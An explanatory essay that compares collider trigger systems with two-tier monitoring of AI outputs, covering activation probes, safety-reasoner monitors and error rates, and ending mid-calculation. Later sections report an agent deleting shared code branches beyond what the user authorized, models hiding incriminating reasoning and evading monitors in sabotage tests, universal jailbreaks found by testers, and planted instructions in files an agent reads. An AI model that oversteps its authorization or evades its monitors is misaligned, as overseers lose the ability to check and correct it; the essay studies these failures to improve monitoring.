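# Two-tier filtering with a fixed output budget: collider triggers as a design for monitoring AI outputs

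## Why collisions and AI outputs must be filtered

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring-shaped machine, 27 kilometres around, in which physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, collide protons at close to the speed of light. Its detectors generate far more data than anyone can store. The two largest, ATLAS and CMS, therefore rely on a trigger, a system that decides in real time which measurements to keep. In the first of its two tiers, fast electronics screen everything crudely and discard most of it. In the second, slower software examines what remains. Developers of large AI systems have a similar problem. Their models produce more text than people can read, a small part of it is harmful, and automatic monitors must pick out the few items that a person will check. Physicists have had limited recording capacity since the first collisions in 2009, and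 the way they divide it up could be a model for allocating a fixed amount of human review.

### The recording problem at the LHC

Protons circulate in bunches, in two beams that run in opposite directions and meet inside the detectors. A bunch crossing occurs when two bunches pass through each other, and an event is the detector's record of one crossing. An event usually contains many collisions, with an average of about 60 in recent running (Toffolin, 2025, *The ATLAS Trigger System*), and the total can be up to about a billion collisions a second (CERN, *Storage*). The trigger keeps or discards all the collisions in a crossing together.

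Physicists generally quote a rate of 40 million crossings a second because the ring has a slot for a bunch every 25 nanoseconds. But *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) reports that at most 2,544 of the 3,564 slots held colliding bunches, so the true average was almost 30 million crossings a second.

An ATLAS event takes up about 1.5 megabytes. Gligorov and Doglioni (2024) estimate in *Summary of the trigger systems of the Large Hadron Collider experiments* that a typical LHC experiment would have to write up to about 40 terabytes a second to record every crossing in full. According to Harris in *CERN hits one exabyte of stored experimental data from the LHC*, CERN's store of LHC data reached one exabyte (a million terabytes) in 2025, after more than 15 years of running. At 40 terabytes a second, a single unfiltered experiment would produce that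 much in about seven hours.

Storage on disk and tape is the last of several limits, and not the tightest. *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* lists them in the order the data reach them. The detector's design sets a hard limit of about 100,000 events a second on its readout; above that rate, the readout is too often busy to accept new events, and recording time is lost. The computing farm behind the readout has limited processing time for each event. The link to permanent storage limits the product of event rate and event size. Computers must then reconstruct each event by working out from raw electronic signals which particles flew where, and CMS could do this promptly for a few thousand events a second.

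Money can relax some of these limits. From 2015 to 2018, ATLAS aimed to record an average of 1,200 events a second. For the run that began in 2022, it doubled the bandwidth to permanent storage, to 8 gigabytes a second, and raised the target to 3,000 events a second (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024, *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3*). This target is an output budget, the number of items per unit of time that the last automatic filter may pass on. The budget is fixed from hour to hour for the people running the detector, but the laboratory can buy a larger one between runs.

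ATLAS filtered collisions in two steps. The first tier, the Level-1 trigger, used custom electronics and coarse data to cut 40 million crossings a second to at most 100,000 events, or one in 400. The second tier, the High-Level Trigger, ran software on the fuller record and cut the 100,000 to about 3,000. Together, the two tiers rejected more than 99.99% of crossings and kept roughly one in 13,000. Toffolin gives a factor of around 10,000, which is also the result of starting from the 30 million crossings a second that actually took place. The second tier rejected a smaller share than the first (97% against 99.75%), but it received only events that the first had already selected as potentially interesting. Without the first tier, ATLAS would have needed a computing farm some 400 times larger.

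All these rates are from before 29 June 2026, when CERN switched the LHC off for an upgrade. The rebuilt machine should start in 2030.

Rejecting 99.99% of the data need not do much damage, because most of it shows processes that physicists already know well. The LHC produced a Higgs boson, the particle whose discovery ATLAS and CMS announced in 2012, roughly once a second among those 40 million crossings. A filter could in principle keep every Higgs boson and leave nearly all of its budget unused, but real filters make mistakes, and a rejected event is normally lost permanently. In Symmetry's *LHC physicists can't save them all*, ATLAS physicist Tae Min Hong said the aim is to "never throw away anything that could be important". The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that experiments often have to require high energies to hold the rate down, which means losing interesting lower-energy events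 along with the background.

### The stream of AI outputs

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of an analysis of real conversations. That is less than a thousandth of the LHC's crossing rate, and text takes up little disk space, but there are too few people to read it all. Reading one day's messages at one a minute would take about five million people an eight-hour shift.

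Very little of that traffic would be worth reading. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes conversations that raise safety concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". The company adds that, because they are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the reported numbers significantly. A developer's figure for how much harm a stream contains is therefore an estimate, and perhaps an unreliable one.

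Harm can also begin with the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a set of classifiers that check a deployed model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour and automatically stop whatever looks suspect. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes stop legitimate work too. In some products, the user may then have to review the stopped action. Other monitors only pass items on for closer examination. An item that a filter passes on is called a flag.

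Cost pushes AI developers towards the same division of labour as at the LHC. A second language model can read everything the first one writes, but Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that checking each step of an agent's work this way is often impractical because it adds so much expense and delay. The cheaper alternative is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) while the model runs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combines the two methods by having probes monitor every interaction and send a set percentage to a more expensive language model. That percentage caps what the second tier has to examine, much as the limit of 100,000 events a second does at ATLAS. The selection differs, however,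 because the probes forward the cases where their classifications are least certain, which are not necessarily those that score highest for danger.

### Measuring a filter

Five terms describe how well such a filter performs. Suppose it screens 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. Prevalence is the share of wanted items in the whole stream, here 1%. ("Wanted" items are simply those the filter is meant to find.) The filter scores each output and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. In this example, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

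Its recall, the share of wanted items that it passes on, is 90%. Physicists call this efficiency. Its false positive rate, the share of unwanted items that it passes on, is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are wanted, is 90 out of 189, or about 48%. A lower threshold would catch more of the ten missed harmful outputs but cause more false alarms.

Recall and the false positive rate each concern one kind of item only, so neither depends on how common harm is. Precision does. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*:

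precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is very small as well.

An invented stream of outputs shows how badly this can turn out, and later sections use the same stream for their calculations. An AI developer's models produce 10 million outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful. The developer's staff can review 300 outputs a day. The figures are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

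The prevalence is now one in 100,000. With the same recall and false positive rate as in the small case, the filter still flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs. But it now screens a thousand times as many outputs, and it wrongly flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is 99,999. The reviewers therefore face about 100,000 flags, of which fewer than one in a thousand is harmful. If they read 300 of these a day at random, they will find a harmful output about once every four days.

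The budget of 300 reviews allows the filters to pass on 0.003% of the stream, a smaller share than the 0.0075% of crossings that ATLAS recorded. If all 100 harmful outputs reached the reviewers, only 200 places would remain for harmless ones, so the filters' combined false positive rate could be no higher than about 0.002%. On a day when the staff use all 300 reviews, precision cannot exceed one third, because only 100 outputs are harmful.

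Published results for single monitors are far from such rates. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless test conversations. The probe then detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in a separate set, while a language model reading the text detected 72.7% under the same limit. At 5%, the invented stream would yield about 500,000 false flags a day, 2,500 times too many. This comparison is rough and probably unfair to the probe, because the harmless test conversations were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic should set it off less often, and because the probe is meant to trigger an immediate intervention rather than select outputs for later review. Still, a gap of that size is a strong reason to put a second filter behind the first.

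### Matching the parts

The table pairs each part of the LHC trigger with its nearest counterpart in AI monitoring. Two of these parts matter later. The trigger menu is the full list of selection rules in force at one time, and the zero-bias sample is a set of events recorded at random.

| Role | ATLAS and CMS | AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Item in the stream | Event (one bunch crossing) | One output of a model |
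| Wanted item | Signal event, such as one with a Higgs boson | Harmful output |
| First tier | Level-1 trigger, in custom electronics | Activation probe or small classifier |
| Second tier | High-Level Trigger, in software | Reasoning model used as a monitor |
| Output budget | Events recorded per second (about 3,000 at ATLAS) | Human reviews per day (300 in the invented stream) |
| Selection rules | Trigger menu, with a threshold for each rule | Categories of harm, with a threshold for each |
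| Check on what the filters reject | Zero-bias sample | Random sample of outputs |

The two fields also share most of their performance measures. Gligorov and Doglioni write that physicists optimise a trigger for high signal efficiency, high background rejection, and an output the experiment can handle. Signal efficiency is recall, and high background rejection means a low false positive rate. The third measure is the output budget, which physicists treat as part of the filter's performance from the start. Alfano and colleagues, by contrast, fix a tolerable false positive rate and report recall at that rate, a natural choice when the main worry is blocking too many legitimate conversations.

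Collider triggers and AI output monitors both must find rare items in a stream too large to examine in full. Triggers have a long record of operation, so their parts are worth considering for AI monitors, though no deployed monitor is known to be a copy of a trigger. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) instead traces the practice of running a classifier that needs little compute before one that needs more to 2001 work by Viola and Jones on detecting objects in images, where the first layer quickly rejected the great majority of negative examples. Physicists have, however, noticed the likeness between triggers and content filters. In 2007, before the LHC had started up, Carroll's *High-Energy Spam Filter* passed on a comparison between the trigger and an email filter by Monica Dunford, a physicist who blogged about the LHC. Carroll thought it apt, partly because users of both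 fear that something they wanted has been thrown away.

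## The first tier: a fast decision on partial information

The Level-1 trigger at ATLAS or CMS must accept or reject each bunch crossing within a few microseconds, using only a small, low-resolution part of the detector's measurements. An activation probe also uses very little of what the language model computes. The trigger leaves data out because it has no time to process more, whereas the probe does so mainly to save money and often has a much looser deadline.

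### One event through Level-1

ATLAS and CMS surround the collision point with layers of detectors. The innermost layer, the tracker, records the paths of charged particles. The calorimeters surround the tracker, absorb most particles and measure their energy. Muons, heavier relatives of the electron, pass through the calorimeters and reach the muon detectors on the outside. Level-1 uses only the calorimeters and the muon detectors, and only a coarse version of their data. For example, *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* describes how the electronics in one of the ATLAS calorimeters add up the signals from four or eight neighbouring cells and send Level-1 the sum.

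*Review of real-time data processing for collider experiments* (Gligorov and Reković, 2023) explains why Level-1 does not use the tracker. Reading the innermost layers at every crossing would require more cables, whose material would scatter the particles and spoil the measurement. When physicists designed the two detectors, reconstructing tracks in time for the Level-1 decision would also have required far too many electronics boards, and the outer layers were good enough for most of the physics they planned to study.

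At ATLAS, the calorimeter sums from each crossing go to several processors at once. One searches for the narrow clusters of energy that electrons and photons leave, another searches for jets (sprays of particles), and a third computes totals for the whole calorimeter. Meanwhile, the muon electronics compare the pattern of hits with the straight line that a muon of infinite momentum would leave, because a muon with less momentum bends more in the magnetic field. Another processor checks combinations of candidates, such as the angle between two of them. The Central Trigger Processor then compares all these results with a list of up to 512 rules.

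At CMS, an event passes if it satisfies any one rule (CMS Collaboration, *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions*, 2020). The electron in this example would pass as "electron or photon", because telling the two apart would require the tracker.

Meanwhile, the electronics keep the full record of the crossing in memory, which *Trigger and data acquisition* (2010) describes as a pipeline. A new record enters every 25 nanoseconds and pushes the earlier ones along. When a record reaches the end, the electronics move it to a second buffer if Level-1 has accepted the crossing and discard it otherwise. The trip takes less than 2.5 microseconds at ATLAS. At CMS it takes about 4, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026). The two pipelines therefore hold about 100 and 160 crossings, and Level-1 is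 always working on many of them at once.

The delay has to be constant as well as short. The readout electronics identify the chosen crossing by when the accept signal arrives, so a signal one step late would save the wrong crossing. *Tracking Triggers for the HL-LHC* (2020) attributes the length of the delay to the size of the buffers on the detector. After a crossing has left the pipeline, even a better decision can't save its data.

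### The readout limit and dead time

After an accept signal, the electronics must move the complete record, including tracker data, off the detector. This step is slow and limits accepts to 100,000 a second. UA1, a CERN experiment of the 1980s, shows the link between readout time and trigger rate more clearly. Gligorov and Reković report that its central tracking chamber took about 25 milliseconds to read out, which capped the rate at 40 events a second.

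Accepted events arrive at uneven intervals, and if two come close together, the readout may not be ready for the second. Dead time is the time during which the trigger cannot accept any collision, however interesting. *Operation of the ATLAS Trigger System in Run 2* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2020) describes two rules that deliberately impose dead time.

Under the first rule, Level-1 had to leave a gap of four crossings, or 100 nanoseconds, after each accept so that the readouts of consecutive events did not overlap. At 90,000 accepts a second, these gaps add up to 0.9% of the time, and ATLAS reported a loss of about 1%.

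The second rule keeps the buffers from overflowing when many accepts come in a burst. It works like a leaking bucket. Each accept adds one unit, the bucket drains at the speed of the readout, and Level-1 can accept nothing while the bucket is full. Short bursts still get through, but if the bucket holds *X* accepts and each takes *R* crossings to read out, the average rate cannot exceed *X* accepts in *X* × *R* crossings.

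Losses from dead time grow much faster than the accept rate. The ATLAS requirements in *Trigger and data acquisition* allowed less than 1% dead time at 75,000 accepts a second and up to 6% at 100,000, so accepting a third more events could cause about six times as much dead time. Because dead time does not depend on what an event contains, it lowers recall by the same percentage for every kind of signal. The nearest counterpart in AI monitoring would be a second-tier monitor that receives so many flags at busy times that it has to skip some.

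### Recall near a threshold

Most Level-1 rules compare an estimated energy or momentum with a threshold. One CMS rule from 2018 accepted events in which more than 100 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, the usual unit of energy in particle physics) appeared to be missing. Energy can appear to be missing because neutrinos, and perhaps unknown particles, escape the detector unrecorded and leave the remaining energy unbalanced.

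If Level-1 measured this imbalance exactly, recall would jump from 0 to 100% at the threshold. But the estimate is coarse. Suppose that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ. For an event with true missing energy *E* and a threshold *T*:

recall = Φ((*E* − *T*) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With *T* at 100 GeV and an invented σ of 20 GeV, Level-1 would accept 16% of events at 80 GeV, 50% at 100, 84% at 120 and 98% at 140. Physicists call the graph of recall against the true value a turn-on curve. In practice they plot recall against the value reconstructed later from the full record, which is much closer to the true value than Level-1's estimate.

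If the turn-on is gradual, the trigger misses some events above the threshold that it should keep and accepts some below it that it should reject. The wrongly accepted events can take up a good deal of the rate, because background events become rapidly more common as energy falls.

How steeply the curve rises depends on the quantity being measured. In two CMS examples that Gligorov and Reković reproduce, the curve for electrons and photons rises steeply and is already flat at the energies physicists go on to analyse, so a single number describes the recall. The curve for missing energy rises so slowly that physicists must model its shape. The ATLAS Collaboration's account of the earlier run suggests that this is because an electron leaves its energy in a narrow cluster, which small shifts in the measurement hardly affect, while missing energy is a sum over the entire calorimeter, so small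 shifts accumulate. Better inputs improve the curve. Toffolin shows that the new ATLAS triggers for wide jets have a sharper turn-on than the older trigger for narrow ones, and a higher recall at the top of the curve.

Adjusting thresholds does not help when no rule targets the signal. Some theories predict particles that would live long enough to decay inside the CMS muon detectors and produce a dense shower of hits there. Until 2022, CMS had no rule for such showers and could catch these events only through their missing energy, with a recall of about 1% for one benchmark model. *High Multiplicity Trigger for Long-Lived Particles in CMS detector* (2026) reports that dedicated rules have raised that recall more than thirtyfold while using only 1–2% of the Level-1 rate.

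### Looser limits after 2030

The high-luminosity LHC will produce up to 200 collisions per crossing, more than three times as many as in recent runs. With so many overlapping collisions, calorimeters and muon detectors alone will not separate signal from background well enough. Physicists are therefore replacing the electronics and relaxing both of the first tier's limits.

| | Until June 2026 | After the upgrade |
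|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, time to decide | 2.5 microseconds (100 crossings) | 10 microseconds (400 crossings) |
| ATLAS, maximum accepts per second | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| CMS, time to decide | 4 microseconds (160 crossings) | 12.5 microseconds (500 crossings) |
| CMS, maximum accepts per second | 100,000 | 750,000 |

CMS will use the extra time to reconstruct tracks. Its new outer tracker has sensors in closely spaced pairs. A fast particle hardly bends between the two sensors of a pair, so the electronics can discard hits from slow particles and send the rest to Level-1 at every crossing. According to *Tracking Triggers for the HL-LHC*, the planned rules would accept about 500,000 events a second with tracks and 4 million without. The layers closest to the beam will still send their data only after an accept signal. In *The High-Level Trigger for the CMS Phase-2 Upgrade* (2022), the second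 tier is meant to analyse everything that Level-1 passes on, up to the full 750,000 events a second.

ATLAS will leave tracks to the second tier and raise the first tier's maximum accept rate further, to a million events a second. *AMD Versal AI-Engines for fixed latency environments* (2026) explains that the first tier, renamed Level-0, will include a Global Trigger that runs on full-detail data from several parts of the detector. Accepted events will be a microsecond apart on average. *High-Speed Semi-FE Readout Module for ATLAS MDT at HL-LHC* (2026) notes that the readout windows of one muon detector will then overlap, so a single hit may appear in the records of two events.

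ATLAS will keep one crossing in 40 at this stage, up from one in 400. The extra recall will come partly from better rules and partly from a larger, more expensive second tier.

### One output through an activation probe

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces activations for every token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, with 8,192 activations per token in each. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues read only the activations at layer 31. They had tried probes at many depths, and accuracy rose until about layer 30, then slowly declined.

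The simplest probe multiplies each of a token's 8,192 numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives one score per token. It then averages the scores over the text. McKenzie and colleagues obtained their best results in development with an attention probe, which has two sets of weights, *v* and *q*. For a text whose tokens have activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, it computes

score = σ( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (*v* · *a*ᵢ) ), where *w*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *a*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *a*ⱼ)

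The product *v* · *a*ᵢ measures how strongly a token points to what the probe detects. The weight *w*ᵢ sets how much that token counts in the total, and the weights add up to one. The sigmoid function σ maps this total to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold, the probe flags the text.

In one of the paper's examples, the words "money" and "launder" rank high on both measures, and the probe correctly classifies the text as high-stakes. In another, "jammer" points to high stakes, but "research" and "purposes" outweigh it, and the text passes as harmless. The probe also wrongly flagged a text about a customer who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the probe no longer flagged the text.

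The probe reads activations that the model has already computed to write its answer, so it adds only about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token by McKenzie and colleagues' estimate. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters would need about 16 billion operations to read the same token, and a second copy of the 70-billion-parameter model about 140 billion. Either would take a million or more times as much computation as the probe. Only someone who runs the model and has access to its activations can use a probe, and each model needs its own.

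### What probes catch

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe to detect high-stakes interactions, in which the model's words or actions could have serious consequences. This category is much broader than harm and can include a request for medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones and those in which a few words were enough to reveal the label. They tested the probe on about 6,500 examples from six other collections, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o supplied the labels for these too, although people checked a sample and mostly agreed with it.

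At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe's recall was 43%, and the best language model in the comparison reached 55%. If the probe's recall carried over to the invented stream, the first tier would discard 57 of the 100 harmful outputs. McKenzie and colleagues suggest a false positive rate of 20–40% for a probe that serves only as a first filter. The probe catches considerably more at that rate, but the second tier would have to read 2 to 4 million outputs a day. This is a much weaker filter than Level-1, which passes only one crossing in 400.

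Training the probe on examples from the setting where it will be deployed may be a more practical remedy. Adding 32 such examples improved the results markedly, and with more of them the probe outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes for a narrower purpose, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks as they reach Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found that long inputs were a serious problem. When a probe averages over the whole text, a long document dilutes a short harmful request until the score falls below the threshold. They solved this by taking an attention-weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeping the highest. The table compares the simple averaging probe, this windowed probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself prompted to act as a monitor.

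| Test set | Averaging probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | | | |
| Short attack requests | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Attack requests inside very long texts | 1% | 97% | 94% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 37% | 74% | 86% |
| Known tricks for evading safeguards | 30% | 98% | 91% |
| Attacks that a model has disguised as stories | 52% | 58% | 79% |
| **False positive rate** | | | |
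| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The windowed probe performs nearly as well as the language model with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, and does better on some test sets. It is weakest against disguised attacks and attacks that unfold over several turns, because their meaning depends on more text than a ten-token window contains. The collider trigger offers no precedent for handling disguise, because protons do not try to evade detection.

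The last three rows resemble a turn-on curve. The windowed probe wrongly flags under 1% of ordinary short requests but nearly 7% of harmless questions about security, which lie much closer to the threshold. Its false positive rate therefore depends on who uses the model, and a developer with many security researchers as customers should expect more false alarms. Physicists can plot recall against an energy that they measure precisely later, but AI developers have no equivalent horizontal axis because there is no agreed scale of harmfulness for text.

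### Probes with a language model behind them

Both teams also used a language model as a second stage after the probe. McKenzie and colleagues sent it the texts whose probe scores were nearest the median, then averaged its scores with the probe's. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model read only 40% of the texts, it and the probe together performed as well as the model did alone on all of them. Adding the probe did not make the strongest language model, Llama-3.3-70B, more accurate, but the combination came close to that model's results with much less computing.

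Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. The probe alone cleared texts that scored below the lower one and flagged those that scored above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the rest. With about 8% of cases going to Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone. The researchers warn that the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, but the cost saving is too large to be due to chance. Google drew on their findings for the probes it now runs on Gemini.

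Neither arrangement works quite like a collider trigger. At the LHC, Level-1 can reject an event by itself, but every event it accepts goes to the second tier, which decides whether to record it. These probes make the final decision whenever their scores are extreme, whether high or low. That suits a system that blocks requests automatically. If people will review the flags, however, the second tier should rank the highest-scoring cases most carefully, which it can't do if those cases never reach it.

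### How long the answer can take

Speed matters most to a probe when something is waiting for its result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a case. In the two larger of the three GPT-5.6 models, classifiers read the activations while the model is writing, in uses that OpenAI considers higher-risk. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user, and a separate check examines the content. It then either blocks the answer or lets the text flow again. (The same kind of classifier also feeds a two-tier monitor that scans all conversations.)

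The pause serves the same purpose as the Level-1 pipeline, which holds material back until a decision arrives. The LHC cannot pause, so its pipeline must hold every new crossing. OpenAI's system holds back only the answers that its classifiers flag, and a slow check makes the user wait but loses no data. The classifier has a hard deadline because it must react before the harmful passage reaches the screen.

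A monitor that only queues outputs for later review can take hours or days to judge them. It cannot prevent the user from reading the answer, so its usefulness depends on whether staff can still act, for example by closing an account. Text takes up so little space that it can easily be stored until the review. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B take up about 16 kilobytes per token, several thousand times as much as the text, so a developer will usually want to run the probe alongside the model even when nobody needs the result that day. If the probe misses something, the developer can run the stored text through the model again and apply a better probe, an option that physicists lose within 4 microseconds of a collision.

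## The second tier: a slower decision on the full record

Once Level-1 accepts an event, the data move from the detector to computer memory, where the fixed deadline of a few microseconds no longer applies, so the High-Level Trigger has time to examine the event in full detail. The second tier of an AI monitor is also slower and more careful than the first, but it does not always have more information. In Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent, both tiers read the same text, and the only difference is that the second reasons before it answers.

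### One event through the High-Level Trigger

At ATLAS, the High-Level Trigger runs on a farm of ordinary computers with about 60,000 processor cores. Toffolin reports that it typically reaches a decision within 300 milliseconds, about 120,000 times as long as Level-1 has. When 100,000 events arrive each second, the farm can spend an average of 0.6 seconds of one core's time on each. A difficult event may take much longer if the software decides on enough easy ones quickly. If each event takes 300 milliseconds, about 30,000 are in progress at any moment.

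The second tier is itself a series of filters, which saves time by rejecting events early. According to *Operation of the ATLAS Trigger System in Run 2*, fast algorithms written specially for the trigger run first, and slower, more precise ones make the final selection from what remains. Each step extracts a feature of the event and tests a hypothesis about it. To tell an electron from a photon, for example, the software can examine the cluster of energy in finer detail than Level-1 did and, if the shape is right, look for a matching track. A photon would not leave a track because it has no electric charge. If the cluster fails the first test, the software skips the second.

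Although the full record is available, the software often reads only part of it. Level-1 marks the regions where it found candidate particles, and many of the later algorithms request data from those regions alone. Other selections, such as those based on missing energy, need data from more of the detector. Toffolin adds that faster track reconstruction has recently allowed the trigger to search the whole tracker too. Working by region saves computing time, but the second tier can repeat a first-tier mistake. If Level-1 finds one muon and misses another, a search confined to the marked region will probably miss it as well.

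*The ATLAS Experiment at the CERN Large Hadron Collider* (2023) describes trigger software designed to reproduce the later analysis as closely as possible. ATLAS uses the same software framework for both. When the two disagree, the trigger either wastes recording capacity on events that the analysis then discards or loses events that the analysis would have kept. In AI monitoring, the later analysis corresponds to the judgement of the human reviewers, so a second-tier model should apply the same written policy as they do.

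ATLAS also distinguishes software failures from rejections. If the system fails while handling an event, the event goes into a separate "debug" stream for later recovery. An AI developer could do the same with outputs on which the second-tier monitor crashes or times out, so that they are not treated as harmless by default.

### A topic classifier and a safety reasoner

OpenAI uses a two-tier monitor on all conversations with its GPT-5.6 models, which it released in July 2026. The monitor covers biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Its first tier consists of fast classifiers that determine only whether a message concerns one of these subjects. In the two larger models, some of these classifiers are activation classifiers like the probes described earlier. Content goes to the second tier if any one classifier flags it, just as an event at CMS needs to satisfy only one rule. This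 makes a miss less likely, but the second tier also receives every classifier's false alarms.

The second tier is a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It identifies which threat in a detailed list an answer matches, if any, and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For example, the first tier should flag a student's homework question about viruses because of its subject, and the second should clear it.

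OpenAI measured the recall of the two tiers together at 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. It deliberately used difficult test cases, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators picked out, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use. Recall on ordinary harmful requests may well be higher. OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate with these figures, so readers can't tell how many legitimate conversations the monitor interrupts. It does acknowledge that the monitor inconveniences legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

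A fixed test set also provides little evidence of how well the monitor withstands people who search for its weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. A universal jailbreak is a technique that defeats the safeguards on many different requests. The testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a case. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

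OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-tier design for the company's next and more capable model. In both generations, the second tier acts without human approval. Human review happens later, at the level of accounts. If an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one. A limit on reviewers' time would therefore restrict how many accounts the automated systems can refer to them, but not how many answers the monitor can block.

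### The same text, read twice

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. It normally asks permission before changing a file or running a command, but users who must approve everything tend to stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a classifier approves or blocks most of the riskier actions.

Fixed rules allow the agent to read and search files, and to edit those in the project it is working on, without going through the classifier. The classifier judges most other actions, including commands to the operating system and requests to outside services. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model, in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is to block, the same model receives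 the same text again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Because nearly all of the input is identical, the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation on it.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to the wrong place. An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and Claude tried to delete copies on a shared server that the user may have wanted to keep.

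| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, normal work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the first had rightly flagged. With only 52 real cases, the miss rates of 6.6% and 17% are imprecise. (As 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number, the figure is presumably an average over repeated runs.)

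Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without saying that it could overwrite the code's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

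Whether missing 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent act without any checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action.

A false positive causes little disruption in this system. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told and looks for a safer way to do the job. It stops to ask the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Limiting the disruption matters because even a low false positive rate adds up over a long session. If the classifier judged 200 harmless actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, it would make an average of 0.8 such mistakes per session.

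### What the second tier should read

At the LHC, the second tier gains accuracy mainly from better data. Anthropic, by contrast, gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and withholds the agent's messages, its reasoning and the files it has read. The agent might argue persuasively in its messages that a dangerous action is safe, and the files and web pages it reads might contain instructions that an attacker has planted. Adding this material also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but also blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

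The AI Security Institute reached a different result with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family. The institute tested whether the model could secretly do something unwanted during a legitimate task. Monitors that read only the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could also read its reasoning. The two findings are compatible. An overeager agent acts openly, but its reasoning may persuade a monitor that its actions are acceptable. A deceptive agent may take actions that look harmless and reveal its purpose only in its reasoning. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

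Access to a model's reasoning may become less valuable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks when testers told it to. A collision's full record is always at least as informative as the coarse one, but an AI model helps to write its own record and can leave out evidence that a monitor needs.

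### How the errors combine

The errors of two successive tiers combine by multiplication. Let *r*₁ be the first tier's recall and *f*₁ its false positive rate. Let *r*₂ and *f*₂ be the same rates for the second tier, counted only over the items that the first has passed on. An item reaches the end only if both tiers flag it, so:

overall recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

overall false positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

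Anthropic reports its figures for the first stage alone and for both together, and these are enough to recover the second stage's own rates. On the real overeager actions, the first stage had a recall of 93.4% and the two together 83%, so:

*r*₂ = 0.83 / 0.934 ≈ 0.89

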